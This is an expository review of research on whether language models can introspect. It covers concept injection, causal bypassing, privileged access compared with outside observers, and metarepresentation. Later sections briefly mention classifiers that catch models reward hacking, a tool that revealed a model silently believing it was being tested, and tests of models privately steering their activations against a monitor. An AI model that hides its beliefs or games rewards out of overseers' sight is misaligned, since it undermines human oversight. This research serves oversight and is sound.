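The clearest test of internality gives the model none of its own words to read. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and recorded only which answer the model favoured for its first token. Three small models located the injection 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary concepts, because the researchers chose concepts that the models had located well in earlier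 trials.

They also found part of the route the information takes. *Attention heads* are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the researchers made one or two heads attend to a different position, the models most often named that position instead.

### When the intervention skips the state

An experimenter can change a state, see the report change, and still not know whether the report depends on the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention may affect the report by another route. Suppose you read a gloomy novel whose narrator keeps saying "I feel low". The book makes you sad, but it also gets the phrase stuck in your head, and that is why you start saying that you feel low. Your report is true, and you wouldn't have made it if you had read a comedy instead,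 but you would have made it even if the novel hadn't made you sad.

```
Grounded report:    intervention ---> state ---> report

Causal bypassing:   intervention ---> state
                    intervention ---> report
```

In both cases, changing the intervention changes the state and the report. To tell the cases apart, we would have to change the state and keep everything else about the intervention the same. If the report then changed too, it would be grounded. Changing only the state is rarely possible with a language model, because training it on thousands of examples changes many things at once.

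Causal bypassing might explain why models trained to prefer gambles call themselves risk-seeking. A hint in a prompt might affect a model's answer and separately lead it to mention the hint. Injecting "bread" might make a model talk about bread whether or not it has noticed anything unusual.

Morris and Plunkett think that detecting an injection is much better evidence of grounding than naming the concept. The pattern for "bread" has nothing to do with injections, so it is hard to see how it could make a model claim to detect one, except through the disturbance it causes. In a later edit, they accept that even detecting an injection might not rule out causal bypassing.

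One possible shortcut is that the injection makes the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect an injected thought is an easy way to do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention bread without claiming to detect an injection, but it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that models still detected injections, without false alarms, when the prompt penalised any mention of a concept.

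Whether naming the concept involves causal bypassing depends on how we describe the target state. If the target is just the added pattern of activations, a model that says "bread" because of the pattern is reporting something that caused its report. If the target is a thought about bread, the pattern might produce the word without producing the thought, which would be bypassing. Lindsey's fourth criterion, that the model represent its state as a state, is partly a response to how easily a model could meet the causal requirement under the first description.

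A self-report can also depend on something that merely accompanies the state. Suppose a model is usually less confident when a question is long. If developers train it to report its confidence, it could learn to base its reports on the question's length instead, and they would usually be accurate. Developers could prevent this by sometimes altering the model's confidence signal without changing the question, and rewarding reports that reflect the change. According to Rubin and colleagues, Zilu Tang and colleagues showed in 2026 that accurate self-reports can rely on correlated information, and that training on interventions reduces the problem.

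### Reporting learned preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report preferences they had learned only from examples. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats with five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 and used these weights to calculate which flat Macbeth should choose.

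To simplify, suppose Macbeth cares only about size, with a weight of 80, and ceiling height, with a weight of −50. On a scale from 0 to 1, one flat scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for ceiling height, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. The first is worth 80 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.2 = 62 and the second is worth 80 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.9 = −5, so Macbeth should choose the first. The models received 50 choices like this for each character, but not the weights.

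The researchers used a new set of choices to work out how heavily each model actually weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine choosing for a character and report those weights. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

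The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from common sense or worked them out by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations. Training them to report the weights of half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved their reports of preferences they already had.

Grounding is harder to establish because the training could have produced the choices and the descriptions separately. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected.

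Atkinson and colleagues looked for the answer inside a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on the same kind of choices and tested it at different points. *Decision performance* is the correlation between the weights the researchers chose and the weights the model used. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the weights the model used and the weights it reported.

| | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
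|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Faithfulness rose sharply even though the researchers never trained the model to describe its preferences.

They think this happened because the model came to store its preferences in earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words could use them. To test this, they took a smaller model that had made good choices but poor reports, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

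Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much models relied on the same components for choosing and reporting. On a scale where 1 would mean an identical pattern of reliance, the average was 0.34 for 32 models that gave accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 that didn't. This is evidence that the accurate reports depended on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, and the researchers allow that some models might be correct confabulators, whose reports are accurate but ungrounded.

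Even if a report is grounded in a stored preference, it may not be grounded in a decision. The models reported their weights in conversations where they had not stated any choice and may not have made one. Similarly, a man who has always hated low ceilings can say so without remembering or imagining any particular flat. His report depends on his preference, but it is little evidence of whether he can observe himself choosing.

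In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues provide some evidence against a different shortcut, in which a model merely repeats the explanations it saw in training. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. A model's explanations often matched its own behaviour better than that of the model it had learned to explain, but only when the explanations in training stayed close enough to its own behaviour.

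### Learning what you think by writing it down

Comșa and Shanahan begin their paper with a line from E. M. Forster: "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" If people learn about their minds this way, requiring internality might exclude some of their self-knowledge from introspection.

Suppose a woman writes in her diary about her new job, notices that she has filled three pages with stories about her old colleagues, and concludes that she misses them. A stranger who read the diary could conclude the same thing, so internality seems right to exclude this. But suppose writing about one of them gives her a pang of sadness, and she notices it. The writing caused the sadness, but she didn't learn of the sadness by reading what she wrote, so this should count as introspection.

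Lindsey's wording is stricter. He says a response doesn't demonstrate introspective awareness if someone could infer the description from the model's earlier outputs. This rule is sensible for an experiment, because the experimenter can't tell whether the model made that inference, but it would be a bad way to decide whether introspection occurred. A woman who tells a friend she is furious, and a minute later tells her husband the same thing, might be noticing her anger both times, even though anyone who heard the first conversation could predict what she would say in the second.

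We could instead ask whether the report would change if the internal state changed and the earlier words stayed the same. If so, the state influences the report, even if the words do too. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" tested this.

The same question helps with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Comșa and Shanahan point out that Gemini could have worked out its temperature in a monologue hidden from the user, and they compare such monologues to human inner speech. But hiding the text wouldn't make the report internal, because if the temperature changed and the hidden text stayed the same, the model would have no way to detect the change.

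A preference is different, because it can influence the activations as well as the text. When Atkinson and colleagues let their Qwen model reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even at the early stage of training when they were otherwise poor. Perhaps it wrote out imaginary choices and inferred its preferences from them, as a reader could have done. Or perhaps writing helped it use information it couldn't otherwise put into words. The researchers could test this by giving the written reasoning to another model and asking it to estimate the weights. If the second model did just as well, the text would contain everything needed for the report.

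A system may sometimes deliberately produce evidence about itself. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by answering a question several times and checking how much the answers agree. People do something similar when they hum a tune to find out whether they remember it. The model would be introspecting under the lightweight definition but not under internality, since anyone could compare the answers. It would still have learned something true about itself that it might not have been able to learn any other way.

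## Requiring better access than an outside observer has

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think an AI system should count as introspecting only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. A model that estimates its uncertainty by comparing several of its own answers doesn't meet this definition, because a user could make the same comparison and learn just as much.

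### What the definition compares

The third party can be a person or another AI system, and may use tools that read the model's activations. Someone with special knowledge, such as the engineer who set the model's temperature, doesn't count, presumably because nobody could do better than someone who already knows the answer. Computational cost is the amount of calculation a process needs, so using slower hardware doesn't change it. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable.

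Let R be a process's reliability and C its computational cost. The model's process p is introspective if

R(p) > R(q) for every outside process q with C(q) ≤ C(p).

Suppose a model reports whether it thinks someone is testing it, and researchers can find out in three other ways.

| Process | Cost | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | 10 | 80% |
| An outsider reads the conversation | 5 | 65% |
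| An outsider applies a classifier to the activations | 8 | 75% |
| An outsider analyses the whole network | 1,000 | 99% |

The model introspects, because its report is more reliable than both of the methods that use fewer resources. The full analysis is more reliable still, but it doesn't count because it uses too many resources. If someone improved the classifier to 80%, the model would no longer be introspecting, because its report would only be as reliable as the classifier.

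The definition doesn't specify which internal states count. Song and colleagues accept that a model with a shortcut to one neuron's value wouldn't intuitively be introspecting, and suggest adding a clause to exclude such low-level states.

### The thermometer

Song and colleagues argue for their definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, and asks whether he has a fever. He reads it and answers correctly. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his answer, so he meets both requirements of Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition. But he isn't introspecting, because the experimenter could have read the thermometer just as easily.

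A fever isn't a mental state, but the same problem arises for a smartwatch that estimates its wearer's stress, so the example is a good objection to the lightweight definition. It is weaker support for requiring better access than an outside observer has, because an internality requirement would also exclude the man's answer, which he got by looking at something outside himself.

### Crazy sentences and high temperatures

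Song and colleagues also reexamined the experiment in which Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged its own sampling temperature. They suspected that models were instead judging how creative the sentence was. To test this, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. Each sentence had to be about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 replies per model.

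All four models nearly always reported that their temperature was high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one. Three also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In the second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and showed them to all four models along with the kind of sentence and subject that the model that wrote each one had been asked for. They compared a model's judgment of its own temperature just after writing with its judgment of the same sentence in a new conversation, and with other models' judgments. None of these judgments was more accurate than random guessing, and models did no better on their own sentences than other models did.

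These results show that the models had no privileged access to their temperature, which isn't surprising, because temperature only affects the choice of tokens after the last layer. The results are less useful for choosing between definitions, because the lightweight definition also requires accuracy and so wouldn't count a wrong answer about temperature as introspective either. Song and colleagues need the thermometer example to show that a correct answer can fail to be introspective.

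### Can another model predict it as well?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection so as to exclude anything a model could have learned or worked out from its training data. Under this definition, a model introspects a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. The statement "I am GPT-4o" would therefore probably not be introspective, because developers are likely to have put it in the training data. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might be, unless the training data included many corrections of the model's arithmetic.

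To test this, Binder and colleagues asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its answer would be "u". It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about itself, and trained a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the first. They could not give an observer all of the first model's training data, so they used the second model as a substitute for such an observer. They then tested both models on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

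| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training wouldn't have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. An older model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

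Llama also became better at predicting the probabilities of its different answers, although its training examples included only the most likely answer to each question. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer with 70% probability. In a task about animals, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

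In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models did badly when the answer depended on a long piece of writing, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can't compute a whole story before producing its first token.

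*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that when a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, the advantage might come from differences between the two models. Suppose Ann and Ben both guess how Ann would finish a sentence, each by finishing it themselves. Ann will usually guess better, even if neither observes anything about their own mind. Singh and colleagues accept that such simulation gives a model privileged access, but think introspection also requires representing the state as a state.

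### An observer that sees only the question

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues used a much simpler observer, a classifier whose only input is the text the model receives. They wanted to know whether success in some earlier experiments had required any access to the model's internal states.

In one of these experiments, Li Ji-An and colleagues measured a pattern in Llama's activations while it read descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They divided the sentences into two groups by how strong the pattern was, showed the model examples from each group, and asked it to classify new sentences. Llama did well, apparently by consulting its own activations. But Singh and colleagues' classifiers did as well or better using only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them.

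They also tested groups that don't correspond to anything meaningful in the text. They assigned the sentences random moral labels, trained a classifier to find those labels in the activations, and used its output to define new groups. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the larger group. However, a system might be able to introspect a meaningful state without being able to report such an arbitrary combination of activations.

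In another experiment, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false information that contradicted what they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict how strong their original belief was, choosing from three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. They may have relied on how common the names are, which affects how well a model remembers facts about them. The comparison wasn't quite equal, since the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30.

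These results show that the models *could* have succeeded without consulting their internal states, but they may have consulted them anyway. Similarly, anyone watching a hiker meet a bear can guess that she is afraid, but she can still notice her fear through introspection. To show that she introspects, a researcher should choose a fear that observers can't infer from her surroundings.

### Untrained models as observers

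Introspect-Bench, a set of tests that *Me, Myself, and π* introduced in March 2026, compares models without training any of them to predict behaviour. This avoids creating the ability the test is supposed to detect. Without writing out any reasoning, a model has to:

- predict a particular word in its answer to a question
- predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through
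- identify which of several similar questions led it to write a given answer
- write clues to a secret word for a new copy of itself to guess.

On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021, meaning a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage).

This is a weaker comparison than Binder's, because the other models had no examples of the behaviour they were predicting. It also compares each model with an average of the others, whereas Song and colleagues would require it to beat every observer that uses no more compute.

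The last two tasks may not involve looking inward. A new copy of a model has access only to the words of the clues, not to the activations that produced them. It might still guess better than another model because it makes the same word associations, just as people can often read their own handwriting when nobody else can. An advantage over outsiders therefore doesn't guarantee that the information came from inside the model.

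The ethical dilemmas also allowed a comparison without an outside observer. GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would decide after reasoning were closer to its actual decisions than its immediate answers were. This might be because it could anticipate its own reasoning. But the score heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the predictions might have scored better just because they were more cautious.

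### An observer that reads the whole conversation

In September 2026, *In-Context Neurofeedback* defined *strict privileged access* by comparing a model with an observer who sees everything it reads and writes but not its activations. A model has this kind of access to a quantity if the observer can't reliably work it out from the text, but the model can because its internal states encode it.

The researchers chose this observer because of a problem with an earlier experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues asked models to change their activations. A model could strengthen a pattern associated with good behaviour just by writing about kind actions, which anyone could do after reading the examples. So the new experiment made models write the same sentence every time.

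The study copied a method from neuroscience in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which brain activity controls its size. A model repeated a sentence 50 times. After each repetition, it received a score from 0 to 100, based on how positive its activations were according to a classifier. It had to raise the score without being told what the score measured. In other sessions, the researchers rewarded negative activations or gave random scores. They also tested patterns associated with morality and truth.

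If a model could control its activations, they should have become more positive when the researchers rewarded positivity than when they rewarded negativity. The researchers also asked the models to classify the sentence, for example as positive or negative, and checked whether these answers shifted in the same way. Across both measures and four models, 45 of 120 tests showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but the effects were all small. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. In the middle layer, activations also became more positive during sessions with random scores, so repeating a sentence seems to change them regardless of the feedback.

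The experiment is a good test of whether models can control their internal states in private, but failing it is weak evidence about whether they can introspect. A model might know its internal state without being able to change it, just as a man can know he is sad without being able to cheer himself up.

An observer who reads only text is also easier to outperform than the third party in Song's definition, who can examine activations. The classifiers that scored the models were right about 73% of the time on average. A model that could correctly report the same information 60% of the time, when nobody could guess it from the conversation, would have strict privileged access. It would still not meet Song's definition if an outsider could run such a classifier using no more computation than the model.

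### When outside tools improve

This difference matters for concept injection, which Singh and colleagues accept as a test that requires privileged access. Rubin and colleagues' model eventually became good at identifying which sentence's activations they had altered, although the text contained no clues to the answer. But a classifier reading the activations had done better still, even early in training. If an outsider could use that classifier with no more computation than the model needed, the model's reports would not be introspective on Song's definition, even if they depended directly on its internal states.

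Such tools are improving. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning, so developing methods that inspect activations directly is more urgent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with two parts. One translates a model's activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Researchers train the parts together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. The tool helped them find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

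Other tools are designed to use little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents classifiers that detect when a model is cheating to get a better score and are efficient enough to run while the model works.

Suppose the classifier in the first table improves from 75% to 85%. The model's report is still right 80% of the time and is produced in exactly the same way, but under this requirement the model has stopped introspecting. Some properties, such as being the tallest person in a family, can be lost because someone else has changed. It would be strange if introspection were one of them, so that a woman could stop introspecting her anger because someone had built a better brain scanner.

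A definition could avoid this by fixing which tools the outsider has, such as those available in 2026, but any date would be arbitrary. It could also limit outsiders to seeing text, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* does. Tools that read activations would then make no difference, but outsiders could still change the result by getting better at interpreting text.

It is also unclear what makes a process "available". Someone with a copy of a model could run the same calculation that produces its self-report. This would be equally reliable and take the same amount of computation, so if it counted as an outside process, no model that someone could copy would introspect. Song and colleagues presumably don't intend this, but excluding copies isn't simple. The part of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool that writes descriptions starts out as a copy of the model it describes, and training then changes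 it. We would have to decide how different it must become before it counts as an outsider.

### Knowing yourself as well as a friend does

Suppose a man and his oldest friend can both tell when he is anxious, and each is right 85% of the time. The man feels it and his friend hears it in his voice. If we applied Song's definition to people, the man wouldn't count as introspecting, assuming his friend's method takes no more computation than his own. He would count as introspecting if his friend moved abroad and nobody else knew him as well.

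Song and colleagues propose their definition only for AI, so they don't have to accept this. But models can tie with observers too. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its own answers. It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was right 76.5%. We can't tell from these scores whether Llama used information from its own activations while GPT-4o relied on patterns in Llama's past behaviour.

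If we excluded the friend as a third party because of the special knowledge gained over so many years, we would also have to exclude GPT-4o, which learned from thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour. Excluding every observer who had studied the system would make it much easier for the system to outperform the remaining observers, and the comparison would be much less informative.

### The practical purpose of self-reports

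Song and colleagues want their definition to identify the kind of introspection that would be useful in AI, not to capture every intuition about extreme cases. If a model's reports about itself were more reliable than an outside evaluation done with the same resources, we could rely less on outside evaluators. A report doesn't offer this benefit if anyone else could have produced it just as well with the same resources.

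This is a good answer to the objection about improving tools. A company that could detect cheating cheaply and reliably with a classifier would have less reason to ask the model whether it had cheated. For the company's purposes, it wouldn't matter that the model still produced its report in the same way.

But a report can be useful without being better than the alternatives. Suppose a model and a classifier each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right beforehand, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 64 of every 68 cases, or about 94%. An auditor would therefore still want the model's report, even though it fails Song's test because it is only as accurate as the classifier.

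The comparison is also hard to make for some of the questions people most want models to answer. Binder and colleagues hoped that an introspective model might one day tell us whether it was suffering. But without an independent measure of suffering, we couldn't tell whether the model's report was more reliable than an outsider's judgment.

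## Requiring that the state be represented as a state

Suppose an experimenter asks a language model what it is thinking about while stimulating some of its neurons to make it more likely to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and completes the sentence with "love". The answer seems accurate, it depends on the stimulation, and the model didn't get it by reading its own words. But Lindsey, who devised the example, denies that the model has shown any awareness of its state, because it recognised nothing about itself until it finished the sentence.

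He therefore adds a fourth criterion to accuracy, grounding and internality. The report must come from a *metarepresentation*, which is a representation of an internal state as a state. Besides a pattern of activations that represents love, the model needs something that represents "a thought about love", and it must have this before or while it produces the report.

This criterion excludes stimulated neurons. If Bar-On is right about the hurt child's "I'm in pain!", it also excludes that exclamation, which the lightweight definition seemed to count as introspection.

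Some cases are hard to classify. After an injection of "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and then broke off to say that this was odd and that it did detect an injected thought. Lindsey treats such replies as failures because the model noticed the thought only after starting to talk about it. Similarly, a man might realise that he is in a bad mood only when he hears himself snap at a waiter.

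### Asking a question that "bread" doesn't answer

Lindsey's evidence for metarepresentation is indirect, which he calls an important limitation. The evidence depends on how he worded the question. If he asks the model "What are you thinking about?" after injecting "bread", an impulse to say "bread" is enough to produce the right answer. If he asks whether the model detects an injected thought, the same impulse doesn't help it say "yes". He argues that to get from the impulse to "yes", the model must have registered something about the impulse, if only that it was out of place.

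Opus 4.1 did much worse when Lindsey asked it "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Injections raised the proportion of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

Registering that something is out of place also requires much less than representing a thought about bread. Lindsey accepts this and says the model may recognise only one property of the thought. But the less the model has to recognise, the easier it is to imagine a simple mechanism that turns unusual activations into "yes" without representing anything about the model's own thinking.

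### Why privileged access is not enough

Singh and colleagues base their main argument on this possibility. They accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, but argue that a system can have such access without introspecting.

Sentiment analysis is one example. When a model decides whether a film review is positive, its later layers use activations that its earlier layers computed. In that sense, the model uses its own internal states, yet nobody thinks it is introspecting on its representation of the reviewer's mood. All of a model's processing works this way, so an answer can depend on activations through ordinary processing alone. The same applies to self-reports. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' norm passes a threshold could detect tampering reliably without representing the tampering as tampering.

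Singh and colleagues explain this additional requirement using *reflection* in programming languages. An ordinary program that stores the price of a loaf can add tax to it. A reflective program can also obtain a description of the stored value, for example that it is a number called "price", and use that description to decide what to do next. Every language model uses its activations as the ordinary program uses the price. Singh and colleagues want to know whether any model also represents its activations as the reflective program represents the price.

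They call this *second-order computation*. The result has to be about another state. Taking that state as input isn't enough, since every layer does that. They borrow a test from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks what we explain by calling something a representation. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms. Describing how the strip bends explains what it does, so we gain little by adding that it represents the temperature.

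The claim they criticise, that models have a dedicated capacity for inspecting their hidden states, combines metarepresentation with a dedicated mechanism. Metarepresentation only requires that a process represent a state as a state, however the process does so. On Carruthers's theory, the man at the bus stop represents his regret as regret without a dedicated mechanism for detecting it. The woman who sees her angry face in a mirror also represents her anger as anger without one.

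### The gaslight condition

Lindsey's experiment included only trials with an injection and trials without one. The claims "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were therefore true on the same trials, so the model's accuracy couldn't show which claim its answers tracked.

Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, the *gaslight* condition, in which they did not alter the activations. Instead, they began the prompt with a long series of statements, such as that the model is obsessed with sushi, that the key to happiness is sushi, and that it must mention sushi in every response. They used 32 concepts, including sushi, justice and Zurich.

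In one version of the experiment, the model could say only that the researchers had injected a thought or that they had not. The table shows how often two of the smaller models said the researchers had injected one.

| Model | No intervention | Injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |

Gemma generated a claim of injection more than four times as often after a gaslight prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which reproduced Lindsey's result most clearly, also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

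In the other version, the model could also answer that the researchers had manipulated the prompt. Singh and colleagues tried two wordings of the question. With one, Llama 3.1 70B performed close to chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often. With the other wording, it answered as follows.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
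| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gave a gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The researchers count this as a failure because the model attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a gaslight prompt, so its answers were somewhat sensitive to the difference. This comparison may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers report results from the layer and injection strength at which each model did best.

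The results are good evidence that success in Lindsey's original experiment doesn't require a model to detect interventions on its activations as such. They are weaker evidence about metarepresentation. A man with a tune stuck in his head may not be able to tell whether he heard it in a shop or it just came to him, but he still knows that he has a tune in his head. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, and that a model might pass their test by learning to recognise a sign of an injection, without representing any of its states as states.

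### Detecting something without knowing what

If a model represented "a thought about bread" when it detected an injection, it should usually be able to say that the thought was about bread. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* by injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Llama, at its most effective layer, claimed to detect an injection in 31.7% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 12.9%. Neither model claimed an injection in the control trials.

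The wrong answers had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers that named a concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when told to name a word. If Qwen had partial access to the content of the injected thought, we might expect it to confuse related concepts, such as trumpets and xylophones, but not to answer "apple" for so many different concepts.

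Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- When the researchers put the injected word into the model's opening reply, in place of "Ok", identification improved more than detection in both models. At one layer in Qwen, correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
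- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then work out what it was or are pushed into saying it. The right word may appear only because the injection keeps making it more likely, as in the "love" example.

Their control questions also show that a "yes" has to be interpreted carefully. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had itself. Even at one of the better layers, a strong injection led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than this, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer.

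Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model's answers could carry more information about the content. When they injected one of nine concepts earlier in a conversation, the answers carried up to 1.66 bits about which one it was. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would require log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that affect a model's choice of words without the model recognising them as traces of a thought.

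If they are right, these models meet Lindsey's criterion only in its weakest form. This might still be introspection, since a person can notice that something is bothering her before she knows what it is. But to count as introspection, the noticing has to be about her own state, and a system could respond to irregularities without representing them as its own.

### How models detect injections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B to see how it gets from an injection to "yes". They used a tool that divides a layer's computation into many small components, called features, and found a two-stage process.

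*Gate* features in the later layers normally push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates *evidence carriers* in earlier layers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes". There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress many of the same gates.

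When Macar and colleagues returned the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates mattered much less for naming the concept. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer and the model only had to complete it, returning the gates to normal activity reduced correct identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

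Detection involves more than a single pattern that pushes the model towards "yes". If there were only one such pattern, adding the difference between two concepts might trigger detection, but subtracting it should not. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, adding and subtracting the difference both triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

The mechanism also seems to develop late in training. Before Google trained Gemma to be an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, learned to tell whether there was an injection when it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies, but not when it was trained only on the better replies.

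This mechanism does detect disturbances, but it's not clear that any part of it represents a thought as a thought. A feature that responds to geological terms presumably represents geology. A gate that becomes less active when many such features are active could work like a more elaborate version of the threshold rule.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that its results indirectly support the fourth criterion. The researchers found that one or two attention heads affect where a model locates an injection, while a group of heads in earlier layers affects whether it reports a location at all. When they restored the earlier group's normal activity, the model often answered "none", even if they gave the later heads information about the location. So the model doesn't translate that information directly into an answer. But an alarm panel that shows a fire's location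 only when its master switch is on also has two stages, and it doesn't represent its own states as states.

In the same study, random patterns of equal size did not make models report a position more often than no injection did. The researchers concluded that the models were not simply detecting anomalies. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers had selected the 300 that models located best and had not selected the random patterns. In Lindsey's experiments, by contrast, models sometimes noticed random patterns, though the patterns had to be strong, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 of 100.

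Rubin and colleagues used concepts and random patterns equally often, and their fully trained base model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time. Even if it made no mistakes with concepts, it must have been right at least 79.2% of the time with random patterns. However, they told the model in the prompt that a sentence had been altered and asked only which one.

### Information that nobody has learned to use

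A classifier trained to tell from a model's activations which sentence an experimenter altered may succeed even if the model has no metarepresentation of the alteration. Early in training, Rubin and colleagues' classifier could nearly always find the altered sentence while the model was still guessing.

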